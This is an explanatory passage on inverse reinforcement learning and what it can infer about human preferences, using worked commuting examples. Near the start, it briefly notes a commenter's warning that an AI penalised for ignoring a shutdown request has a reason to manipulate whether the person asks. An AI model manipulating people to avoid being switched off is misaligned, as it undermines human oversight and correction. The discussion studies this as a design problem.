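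A reward function can't represent some preferences, even with perfect memory. Suppose the driver wants the shortest average trip that keeps her chance of a jam at 10 per cent or less. The bridge averages 28 minutes but jams on two mornings in ten, which is too risky for her, so she prefers the long road, which takes 35 minutes and never jams. Tossing a coin to choose the road would give an average of 31.5 minutes and a 10 per cent chance of a jam, so she prefers the coin toss to either road. But the expected reward of the coin toss is halfway between the expected rewards of the two roads, so it can't be higher than both. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints of this kind can violate the independence axiom.

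Preferences about what *would* happen are also a problem. One commenter on Byrnes's post gives the example of wanting to be able to turn off an AI. Similarly, the driver wants a car that would stop if she told it to, even if she never tells it to. A car that would obey and a car that would not can produce identical histories, so no reward on histories can distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that preferences between policies depend only on the outcomes the policies produce. A designer could penalise the car for ignoring a request, but the commenter warns that an AI with such a goal has a reason to manipulate whether the person makes the request.

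### Choosing an outcome and living through it

A person's choices may not match how she feels about the results. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes *decision utility*, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from *experienced utility*, how good or bad it feels at the time. The paper's example is a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. Inverse reinforcement learning infers decision utility, so it would assign the two toasters equal value for him.

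People with normal memories make subtler mistakes. In one study, patients rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, and later judged the procedure as a whole. Their later judgments had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of their discomfort at the worst moment and at the end, but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but these patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the others did.

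If patients rate a procedure by the average of its worst and final discomfort, their preferences also depend on history. Suppose discomfort is 2, 5 and 8 in three successive minutes, which gives an average of 8. Adding a minute at 4 lowers that average to 6, although total discomfort rises from 15 to 19. To match the patients' ratings, a sum of rewards for single minutes would have to give the added minute a positive reward. But if discomfort is 4 throughout, another minute at 4 leaves the rating unchanged, so its reward would have to be zero. A learner could reproduce both ratings only if its state also recorded the worst discomfort so far.

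### Predicting one's own feelings

People also make systematic errors about how they will feel. Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues compared young academics' forecasts of how getting or missing a permanent post would affect them with reports from people who had been through it. The forecasts were more extreme. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, review this study and many others, and conclude that people foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change. They write the predicted utility of an outcome $c$ as

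$$\tilde u(c,s \mid s') = (1-\alpha)\,u(c,s) + \alpha\,u(c,s')$$

where $s$ is the condition the person will be in and $s'$ is her condition now. With $\alpha = 0$ she predicts correctly, and with $\alpha = 1$ she expects to feel exactly as she does today.

In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, and the researchers told them at which of these times the snack would arrive. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack.

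| | Will be hungry | Will be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry now | 78% | 42% |
| Full now | 56% | 26% |

Loewenstein and colleagues suggest treating the 78 and 26 per cent as true preferences, since those workers didn't have to predict a change in their hunger. Hungry workers who expected to be full chose unhealthy snacks 42 per cent of the time, which is between those two figures. If we treat the percentages as a rough measure of utility, $\alpha$ is (42 − 26)/52, or about 0.3, for these workers, and (78 − 56)/52, or about 0.4, for those who were full and expected to be hungry.

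A bias like this can produce a consistently bad policy. Suppose a convertible is worth £10 a day to a driver in sunshine and £2 in rain, half of all days are sunny, and the car costs £7 a day. Its average worth is £6 a day, so she shouldn't buy it. But with $\alpha = 0.4$, she expects an average of £7.60 on a sunny day and £4.40 on a rainy one, so she buys it on the first sunny day. Loewenstein and colleagues predict that people will tend to buy too many durable goods when they have several chances to buy and can't easily reverse the purchase. An assistant that orders whatever she would choose at the moment will make the same mistake.

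Marklund and Van Roy's method can't correct a person's mistaken forecast of her own feelings. It separates what she thinks will happen from how good she thinks it will be, and the mistake is in the second judgement. Mistaken beliefs about outside events, such as traffic, are easier to check, because the learner can compare them with records. To check a forecast of her feelings, it has to ask her again when the time comes.

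### Which judgement is the true preference?

Which of these judgements we use can reverse a decision. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, people who weren't patients predicted that life on long-term dialysis would score 0.39, while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. Suppose an operation would restore perfect health half the time and kill the patient otherwise. If we treat the scores as utilities, the operation is worth 0.5, which is better than dialysis by the non-patients' prediction but worse by the patients' own ratings.

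Economists have usually relied on people's choices to measure utility. Kahneman and colleagues reject two standard reasons for this. Against the claim that nobody can measure feelings, they cite the orderly ratings that people give of pain. Against the claim that rational people will choose what feels best anyway, they cite the errors people make when they choose. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) explore judging economic policies by experienced utility, or how outcomes feel to people, instead. They argue that people underestimate how well they will adapt and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about.

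But people care about more than their experiences. Byrnes imagines Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. She would refuse a machine that made her believe she had saved it, however good that felt, because she wants the forest to survive. Relatedly, *Back to Bentham?* limits its analysis to cases where a separate value judgement has already made experience a relevant criterion.

The amnesiac and Sally are fairly easy cases. The amnesiac would avoid the faulty toaster if he knew about the shock, so his experience corrects a factual mistake. Sally's feelings don't correct a mistake, because she hasn't made one. Dialysis is harder, because a healthy person may underestimate how well she would adapt and also care about things that a patient's rating leaves out, such as being free to travel.

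A learner could tell her what patients report and ask her again. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, getting people to think carefully about adaptation sometimes brings their predictions closer to patients' own ratings. If she still prefers the operation, more data about her choices or the patients' feelings won't settle whether the learner should follow her choices or the patients' feelings.

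## When does the inferred preference match the true one?

Suppose we have settled which of a person's judgements to treat as her true preference, and that some reward expresses it. A learner doesn't have to recover the exact values of that reward. If a driver's true reward is −1 for each minute at the wheel and the learner infers −2, every trip's penalty doubles, but the same trips come out best. However, a small numerical error can reverse the preference. Rewards of −0.001 and +0.001 per minute are almost the same number, but the shortest trip is best under the first and the longest is best under the second.

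### What counts as a match

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) count two rewards as matching if they have the same best policies or, by a stricter standard, if they rank all policies in the same order.

An inferred reward that has the same best policies as the true one is enough if the learner can find one of those policies, but Skalse and Abate point out that in most complex environments it may not be able to. Suppose the driver can also take a ferry, and the average trip takes 24 minutes by the bridge, 35 by the long road and 50 by the ferry. A learner whose reward is −24 for the bridge, −35 for the ferry and −50 for the long road correctly ranks the bridge best. But if its training stops before it finds out how good the bridge is, it will choose the ferry, which takes her 15 minutes longer than the long road.

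Both kinds of match apply to one environment, with particular transition dynamics and a particular discount factor. A stronger match would require two rewards to rank every gamble over trajectories in the same order, so that they agree whatever the dynamics are. The Alignment Theorem guarantees this for comparisons that satisfy its axioms, but watching an expert act in a single environment doesn't.

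### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change a reward without changing which policies are best. We choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its *potential*, and set

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here the reward can depend on the next state $s'$ as well as on $s$ and $a$. This is *potential-based shaping*. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Along a trajectory, nearly all of these terms cancel:

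$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ approaches zero over a long trajectory, and is zero if the task ends in a state with zero potential. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on where the trajectory starts. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

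To check this with numbers, suppose the driver can go straight to work or stop at a café on the way. The discount factor is 0.9 per step, and the potential is −10 at the café and zero at home and at work.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to work | 5 | 5 |
| Home to café | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7 |
| Café to work | 4 | 4 + 10 = 14 |

Under the original reward, stopping at the café is worth 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, compared with 5 for going straight to work. Under the shaped reward, the stop is worth −7 + 0.9 × 14, which is also 5.6. If home had a potential of 3, both options would lose 3, and stopping would still be worth 0.6 more.

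The shaped reward seems to describe someone who dislikes going to cafés and loves leaving them. But it fits her behaviour as well as the original reward does, so we can't tell how she feels about cafés from the reward a learner infers for a single step.

Three changes to a reward preserve its ranking of policies: shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and what Skalse and Abate call *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. They prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when some combination of these changes turns one into the other.

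### Which rewards fit the same behaviour?

A reward is only *partially identifiable* if several candidates would fit even unlimited data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which candidates remain for each of the standard behavioural models, assuming the model is correct.

If the expert is Boltzmann-rational or follows the maximum causal entropy model, the remaining rewards differ from the true one only by shaping and redistribution. Both changes preserve the ranking, so any of the remaining rewards can be used for planning in the same environment.

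An optimal expert reveals less, because her actions show which option is best but not by how much, or how the others compare. If the driver always takes the bridge, a learner can't tell whether she would rather take the long road or the ferry. The rewards that fit her behavior all give the right best policies, but they needn't give the right ranking of policies, except in a trivial environment with one state and two actions.

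The learner can't even identify all the best policies unless the expert sometimes takes every action that ties for best. If two routes are equally good and she always takes the same one, the learner can't tell that the other is as good. If she never visits a state, the reward there could be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make going there better than what she did.

Comparisons can reveal more, and it helps if the evaluator sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose two people never make mistakes and both rank a clear crossing above the long road and the long road above a jam, so they give identical answers about finished trips. One cares only about time, so for her a 60-minute jam counts as 60 minutes. The other hates jams so much that one counts as 200 minutes. With a jam on one morning in ten, the bridge counts as 24 minutes on average for the first person and 38 for the second, so only the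 first should take it over the 35-minute road.

If they followed the Boltzmann rule instead, the person who hates jams would choose a jam over the long road less often, which would show how much worse the jam is for her. Skalse and colleagues prove that if evaluators follow this rule and judge clips by partial return, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible step exactly. This requires comparing clips of different lengths, including empty ones, because comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine the constant that caused trouble in the delivery game.

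### A harmless ambiguity becomes harmful

Redistribution makes no difference until the dynamics change. Consider another driver, who knows that the bridge jams on one morning in ten. A learner knows this too, and also knows that the long road is worth −35 to her. From how often she takes the bridge, it works out that the bridge is worth −24 on average. At least three rewards fit:

| What she might be like | Clear crossing | Jam | Average with 10% jams | Average with 50% jams |
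|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hates jams | −15 | −105 | −24 | −60 |
| Cares only about time | −20 | −60 | −24 | −40 |
| Finds jams restful | −25 | −15 | −24 | −20 |

If $\beta$ is 0.1, all three predict that she takes the bridge on 75 per cent of mornings. Then roadworks begin and the bridge jams on half of all mornings. If she hates jams or cares only about time, she should switch to the long road. If she finds jams restful, the bridge is now even better for her. The learner cannot determine which is right from data collected before the roadworks, however much it has.

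Skalse and colleagues prove a very general version of this, in which a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly could give an action any average reward wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example on a grid where the preference can reverse completely. On a slippery grid, a step to the right is equally likely to land on the square directly to the right, the square above that one, or the square below it. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these squares, while a second gives −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each of the other two. Both average 1, so they predict the same behaviour. On a dry grid, a step to the right always lands on the square directly to the right, so the first reward encourages moving right and the second discourages it.

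This result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, redistribution is impossible, but shaping still leaves some ambiguity because the learner can average the shaping term over the next states. Adding the averaged term preserves the ranking only under the dynamics used to compute the average.

More varied data can help the learner distinguish the three rewards. If it also watches the driver during the roadworks, it should see her take the bridge on 8, 38 or 82 per cent of mornings, depending on which reward is hers. Villin and colleagues' method uses this kind of variation by choosing the conditions under which the expert demonstrates. This works only if the driver knows that the roadworks have made jams more common. If she still expects a jam on one morning in ten, she will keep taking the bridge 75 per cent of the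 time, and the learner will wrongly conclude that she finds jams restful.

### When a wrong behavioural model does no harm

So far the learner has had the right behavioural model. In practice it never quite does, and Skalse and Abate cite evidence that human data differ observably from data simulated with the standard models. They ask which errors are harmless. Let $f$ be the learner's model, which gives the policy it expects for each reward, and let $g$ give the policy the person would really follow. If her true reward is $R^*$, the learner sees $g(R^*)$ and settles on some reward $R_H$ with

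$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

The learner's model is *robust* to this error if $R_H$ always matches $R^*$, whatever $R^*$ is. Skalse and Abate also require that the model can explain any policy the person might follow, and that the inferred reward would match $R^*$ if the model were correct.

Under these conditions, they prove that an error is harmless exactly when the person always acts as the learner's model predicts for *some* reward that matches hers. The learner may then infer that other reward, but this does no harm because it matches. For the standard models, this gives the following conditions:

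| The learner assumes | Best policies are right exactly when | Ranking is right exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert | The model has no error | Never guaranteed, even with no error |
| Boltzmann-rational expert | In every state, she takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often | The only error is in $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy expert | She acts as the model predicts for some reward with the same best policies as hers | The only error is in the weight given to randomness |

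An error in $\beta$ is harmless because it only rescales the reward. Suppose the driver who knows the traffic has a $\beta$ of 0.2. The bridge saves her 11 minutes on average, so she takes it on 90 per cent of mornings. A learner that assumes a $\beta$ of 0.1 infers a saving of 22 minutes from the same choices. It doubles every other difference too, so it still ranks the policies correctly.

If we need only the best policy, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates much larger errors. Suppose the driver takes the bridge on 60 per cent of mornings, the ferry on 25 and the long road on 15, although the long road is much better for her than the ferry. The learner will wrongly rank the ferry above the long road, but it will correctly rank the bridge first.

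However, a learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert can infer the wrong preferences if the expert follows the maximum causal entropy model, even though the two models look very similar. Suppose a walker can take a path worth 10, or a turning that leads to a choice of two paths worth 9.5 each. The path worth 10 is the best option, but the soft value of the turning is 9.5 + log 2, or about 10.2, because it counts the extra alternative as an advantage. A maximum causal entropy expert therefore takes the turning 55 per cent of the time. A Boltzmann-rational expert with $\beta = 1$ would take it only 38 per cent of the time, so a learner that assumes this kind of expert concludes that the turning is better. It then plans a route worth 9.5 when one worth 10 was available.

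The optimality model tolerates no errors because it treats every action the expert takes as one of the best available. Whenever she takes a worse action, the learner wrongly includes it in the best policy. The Boltzmann-rational model also uses how often she takes each action, and it infers that the most frequent one is best. Those frequencies can be wrong without changing which action is most frequent.

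Skalse and Abate conclude that the Boltzmann-rational model is the most robust of the three, followed by maximum causal entropy and then optimality. Its condition is still demanding, because it has to hold in every state. The driver who overestimates the risk of a jam fails it when she chooses her road, because she takes the long one on 85 per cent of mornings.

### The wrong discount factor

In the table of conditions, "best" means best under the discount factor and transition dynamics that the learner assumes. Skalse and Abate prove that if either differs from what the expert uses, none of the standard models can guarantee that the inferred preference has the same best policies as the true one. The only exception is that a wrong discount factor doesn't matter if the expert's actions don't affect which state comes next.

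For instance, suppose the driver in the café example has a discount factor of 0.8. The true rewards are still 2 for going to the café, 4 for going from there to work and 5 for going straight to work. Stopping at the café is then worth 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 to her, 0.2 more than going straight to work. If she is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, she stops there on 55 per cent of mornings.

The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9. To make things easy for it, suppose we tell it the two rewards for arriving at work, so that it has to infer only the reward $r$ for going to the café. It looks for the value that explains an advantage of 0.2:

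$$r + 0.9 \times 4 - 5 = 0.2$$

This gives $r = 1.6$ instead of 2. Someone then corrects the discount factor to 0.8 but keeps the inferred reward. The café is now worth 1.6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.8. That is less than 5, so the learner sends her straight to work, even though she would rather stop at the café.

The learner still recommends the café if nobody corrects the discount factor. A Boltzmann-rational learner that uses the same wrong discount factor to infer the reward and to plan will recommend the expert's most common action in every state, as long as the environment stays the same. The error in the reward compensates for the error in the discount factor, much as the reward for driving through the gate in Nottingham compensated for an error in the map.

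A much smaller error in the discount factor can also reverse the preference if the learner has to infer all three rewards. Suppose her discount factor is 0.89, so that the café is ahead by 0.56. A learner that assumes 0.9 can explain this with rewards of −88.04 for going to the café, 104 for going on to work and 5 for going straight there. With the correct discount factor, these rewards make the café worth −88.04 + 0.89 × 104 = 4.52, so going straight to work is again better.

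Few people would consider such a reward plausible. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all possible rewards, but it doesn't imply that a learner will choose this one. Skalse and Abate note that the result may no longer hold if we restrict which rewards are possible. For example, if only one kind of step can have a nonzero reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best. A learner that prefers simple rewards may also be safe if the true reward is simple. But ruling out extreme numbers isn't enough, because the error that gave 1.6 instead of 2 didn't involve any.

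Skalse and Abate find the result about discounting surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily and it can be hard to work out afterwards which one an expert used. There may be no correct value, because many behavioural studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, meaning that their discount rate changes with the delay, while the standard models use a single constant factor.

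The proof for transition dynamics covers any behavioural model whose predictions depend on the reward only through the optimal $Q$-values, so a more realistic model of how people make mistakes won't necessarily solve the problem. The learner's mistake about the driver's traffic forecast is an example of this problem. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that even very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

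### Planning for the worst remaining reward

Most methods pick one of the rewards that fit the data and plan as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this choice is arbitrary and gives no indication of how much could go wrong. They propose choosing the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest:

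$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \big[ J^*(r) - J^{\pi}(r) \big]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards still possible, $J^{\pi}(r)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, and $J^*(r)$ is the best return any policy could achieve under $r$. The minimum of this worst-case loss also measures how uninformative the data are for the task.

In the roadworks example, suppose the learner knows only that the driver's reward lies somewhere between "hates jams" and "finds jams restful" in the earlier table. If the learner always takes the bridge, she could lose the equivalent of 25 minutes a day, because she might hate jams. If it always takes the long road, she could lose 15, because she might find them restful. If it takes the bridge with probability $q$, her expected loss is $25q$ in the first case and $15(1-q)$ in the second. The larger of these is smallest when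 they are equal, at $q = 0.375$, which limits her expected loss to about 9.4 minutes a day.

This guarantee requires using the bridge on 37.5 per cent of mornings. If she cares only about time, that wastes about 1.9 minutes a day, because the long road is 5 minutes faster on average. Planning for the average reward, as Ramachandran and Amir do, would mean taking the long road every day if all the rewards in this range were equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli chose the worst-case method, which ignores how likely each reward is, because they assume that the learner has no probabilities for the rewards.

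The guarantee also depends on limiting the possible rewards. Without a limit on how much she might love or hate jams, either road could be arbitrarily bad for her, and no policy would have a finite worst-case loss. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by requiring rewards to lie between 0 and 1, but they acknowledge that the worst-case loss may still be too large to accept. In that case the learner needs more data, or we have to settle for a weaker guarantee.

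Finding the worst-case policy can be difficult too, and no single simple algorithm works for every task and type of data. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how strongly someone prefers one given policy to another, which requires no planning. It finds the largest and smallest differences in return that the remaining rewards allow and gives the midpoint, so the error is at most half the distance between the two extremes.

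One test of Rob-ReL used a simulated person, Alice, who has preferences about three kinds of object on a three-lane road. Her true preference for always steering right over always steering left was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons, the reward functions still consistent with the feedback gave values from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL's estimate was 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. Picking one of those reward functions arbitrarily could have given an error of up to 1.64. But the range includes both positive and negative values, so the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice preferred.

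This test used exact policies and dynamics. When Rob-ReL has to estimate them from data, the number of trajectories that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the fifth power of the task's length, ignoring logarithmic factors. A task twice as long could therefore require 32 times as many trajectories, if everything else stays the same.

The worst-case guarantee also fails if the learner's set of possible rewards excludes the true one, which can happen when its behavioural model is wrong. Lazzati and Metelli allow for some error by letting the expert's return fall up to $t$ short of the best possible. If the driver who overestimates the risk of a jam takes the long road every morning, a learner with $t = 0$ again infers that she would give up at least 11 minutes for it, which excludes her true preference. With $t = 11$, it infers only that she doesn't dislike the long road, so the set includes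 her true preference.

Someone would have to know in advance that her mistakes could lose her 11 minutes a day. The larger set also makes the learner more cautious. If we assume she would give up at most 28 minutes for the long road, the worst-case policy takes the bridge on 39 per cent of mornings. That is better for her than never taking it, but she would save the most time by taking it every day.

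## What if the expert predicts the future wrongly?

If the learner allows for an 11-minute mistake, the driver's true preference stays among the possibilities, but the learner still doesn't know that her mistake is about traffic. It could instead treat the driver's forecast as a second unknown and try to infer from her behaviour both what she wants and what she expects.

### One habit, two explanations

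The driver takes the long road on 85 per cent of mornings. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the learner can explain this with any jam probability $p$ and any liking $b$ for the long road, in minutes, that satisfy

$$b = 32 - 40p$$

At $p = 0.8$ she has no liking for the long road, and at $p = 0.1$ her liking for it is worth 28 minutes, as in the first example. Every pair of $p$ and liking in between fits equally well, so observing another year of ordinary mornings wouldn't help us choose among them.

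Suppose the radio then reports that the bridge is clear, and she believes it. Now $p$ is zero, so her choice depends only on $b$. The chance that she takes the bridge is $\sigma(0.1 \times (15 - b))$, which is 82 per cent if she cares only about time and 21 per cent if she has the 28-minute liking. If the learner thought these two explanations equally likely, seeing her cross once raises the probability that she cares only about time to 79 per cent, and seeing her cross on three such mornings raises it to 98 per cent.

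The learner would learn almost nothing from a report of a jam, because the expert would take the long road 92 per cent of the time under one explanation and more than 99 per cent under the other. The learner would learn more from news that would change the expert's mind if her forecast were the reason for her habit.

The calculation assumes that she believes the radio. If she ignores it, she still expects 52 minutes on the bridge and still usually takes the long road. After three mornings on the long road, a learner that assumes she trusts the report would assign 99 per cent probability to a preference for that road, which she doesn't have. Joint inference therefore still needs an assumption about her beliefs, in this case about how she updates them.

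### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a Bayesian learner that makes this kind of inference. It assigns a probability to each of many possible combinations of preferences, beliefs, level of random error and way of discounting the future, then updates those probabilities using the person's observed actions.

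Some of these possible people discount hyperbolically, giving an outcome $d$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kd)$. They may plan to walk past a doughnut shop to a vegetarian café but give in when they get near the doughnuts. A *naive* person doesn't foresee this, while a *sophisticated* one does and may take a longer route to avoid the temptation.

In one of the paper's examples, someone takes the longer route to the café, passing a noodle shop that is closed. She may be avoiding the doughnuts on the shorter route, or she may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed. Her route is good evidence that she likes noodles if she believed the shop was open, but no evidence either way if she knew it was closed. The learner assigns a probability to each explanation.

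The researchers compared the learner's inferences with people's. They asked 40 people to explain the walk past the noodle shop and 31 others to explain a walk that ended at the doughnut shop. In both cases, the learner and the participants agreed on the three most plausible types of explanation, and both rated false beliefs and simple preferences above problems with temptation. Another 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once. Of these participants, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café, and the learner gave that preference a probability of 0.59. A learner without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts.

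A result of 54 per cent, with a margin of error of 7 points, is close to an even split. The comparison shows that the learner reasons somewhat as people do, but it can't show that the learner or the people were right, because the person in the example was fictional. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs standards other than human judgement.

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, treat the expert's reward, her beliefs about the dynamics and the real dynamics as three separate unknowns. The probability of a demonstration is

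$$\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The policy $\pi$ depends on the expert's reward and beliefs, and $P$ describes the real dynamics. The learner adjusts the reward, the beliefs and $P$ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible.

In their experiments, however, the researchers assumed that the expert's beliefs were correct, so the learner could use her actions as evidence about the world. A simulated expert crossed terrain taken from satellite images, where a move succeeded 80 per cent of the time in the open and 30 per cent in forest. If she avoids the forest, the learner can infer that moving there is difficult, even if the demonstrations include few attempts. The method needed fewer demonstrations than maximum causal entropy to estimate the dynamics and the policy well, and its estimates worked better on a second map.

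For our driver, the same assumption produces the 28-minute error again. If the learner instead estimates her beliefs separately, it will stop at whichever pair $(p, b)$ on the line $b = 32 - 40p$ it reaches first.

### Learning the forecast first

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, avoid this problem by starting with tasks where the learner already knows what the person wants. For each such task $i$, with a known reward $R_i$, the learner looks for the believed dynamics $T$ that best explain the person's actions:

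$$\max_{T} \sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) \quad \text{where} \quad Q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big]$$

These are the soft Bellman equations again, but here the learner fixes the reward and solves for the person's beliefs about the dynamics. It can then use those beliefs to infer her reward in other tasks.

Suppose the learner knows that on days with an early meeting, the driver cares only about getting to work quickly, so $b$ is zero. If she still takes the long road on 85 per cent of those days, $p$ must be 0.8. The learner can also use 0.8 on ordinary mornings, provided the driver's forecast is the same on both kinds of day.

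A single known task usually isn't enough to infer what a person believes her actions will do. If she always walks to the same square, the learner could explain any path by supposing that she thinks every step leads straight there. To rule this out, Reddy and colleagues used several tasks with different goals. They also tried assuming that the person expects only outcomes that some action could really produce, which helped in some cases.

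They tested the method on a seven-by-seven grid where any of the 49 squares could be the target. The simulated user had the controls mixed up, so that pressing "left" might move her down, but she acted almost optimally given what she thought the buttons did. A maximum causal entropy learner that assumed she knew the controls could not learn her reward. The same learner recovered accurate rewards when it used the beliefs the new method had learned. A version of Herman and colleagues' method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

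The researchers also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The learner was given the goal and searched for a version of the game's physics in which the players' actions would have made sense. It found that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. When players had assistance, the program worked out where they expected each action to take the craft and chose the action that would actually take it there.

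Each person played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without. With help, they made significantly more successful landings and crashed significantly less often. They took 84 actions a minute, up from 18, and their agreement that "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The program used a model trained on earlier players, so it was correcting an error that players largely shared.

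This is good evidence that a learned model of people's expectations can be useful, but the researchers set the goal in the study, so they didn't infer anyone's preferences. The evidence about rewards comes only from the simulated user. People with slow reactions would also play as if the game were slower, so the learned speed may reflect their reflexes as well as their beliefs. The method worked with very simple descriptions of belief, with at most seven parameters in the continuous tasks.

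### Why more data and simpler explanations don't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner couldn't do without known tasks, however much data it had. They describe a person as a reward combined with a *planner*, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour, including all her false beliefs, biases and mistakes. The learner observes only the resulting policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

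If any planner is possible, every reward is compatible with every policy, because the person's planner could ignore the reward and still produce the behaviour we saw. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) makes this point by showing that a reward and a planner together contain strictly more information than the policy they produce.

This is worse than the ambiguities in the previous section, which the learner could reduce by watching the expert under different dynamics. Here the learner could know exactly what the expert would do in every situation and still not know what she wants. Whatever policy the learner then follows, some reward consistent with everything it has seen would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss. If the worst possible mistake loses an hour, every policy risks losing at least half an hour.

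Scientists face a similar problem whenever several theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue as follows:

1. A planner and a reward together produce the policy, and running one on the other takes very little extra code. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself.
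2. We can turn a description of the policy into an explanation with very little extra code. For example, we can say that the person has no preferences and simply follows this policy. Or we can give her a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward.
3. These empty explanations are therefore about as short as an explanation can be. A realistic account of someone's values and biases has to specify more than her behaviour, so it will be longer.

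We could exclude the empty explanations by hand, but another explanation is harder to exclude. If we reverse the sign of the reward and suppose the person is trying to minimise it, we predict exactly the same behaviour. This explanation is hardly any longer than the original.

The opposite explanation of the driver's behaviour is that she loves every minute at the wheel but reliably chooses badly, with a reward of +1 per minute and a $\beta$ of −0.1. The Boltzmann rule multiplies the two, so the signs cancel and every probability stays the same. She would still take the long road on 85 per cent of ordinary mornings and the bridge on 82 per cent of mornings when the radio says it is clear. The traffic report helped distinguish a false forecast from a liking for the long road, but it can't help distinguish either explanation from the version with both signs reversed. A learner that accepted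 the opposite explanation and planned well on her behalf would keep her in traffic for as long as possible.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data can distinguish the theories, but the choice between them hardly matters because we can use either to make predictions. The choice between preferences does matter, because a learner that has to act on them would do opposite things depending on which it inferred.

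The argument about simplicity is partly informal, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and we could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this. They claim only that the result holds in any reasonable language, and they note that nobody has settled what "reasonable" means. The argument about opposite rewards depends less on the language, because almost any language can express a change of sign briefly.

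They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about a person's reward or planner that can't be established by observing her behaviour. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational. The participants who explained the walk past the noodle shop did so easily, presumably without considering that the walker might have wanted the worst lunch available.

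### How much does a learner have to assume?

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests whether fairly weak assumptions are enough. It gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late. A learner that treats mistakes as random can't infer whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

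They assume that a person plans the same way in similar situations, and they train a neural network to imitate her planning. That still doesn't rule out the opposite reward, so they add one of two assumptions. The first is that her reward is known in some of the tasks, as in Reddy and colleagues' method. The second is that she is close to optimal, so the network starts by imitating an optimal planner and then adjusts to her behaviour.

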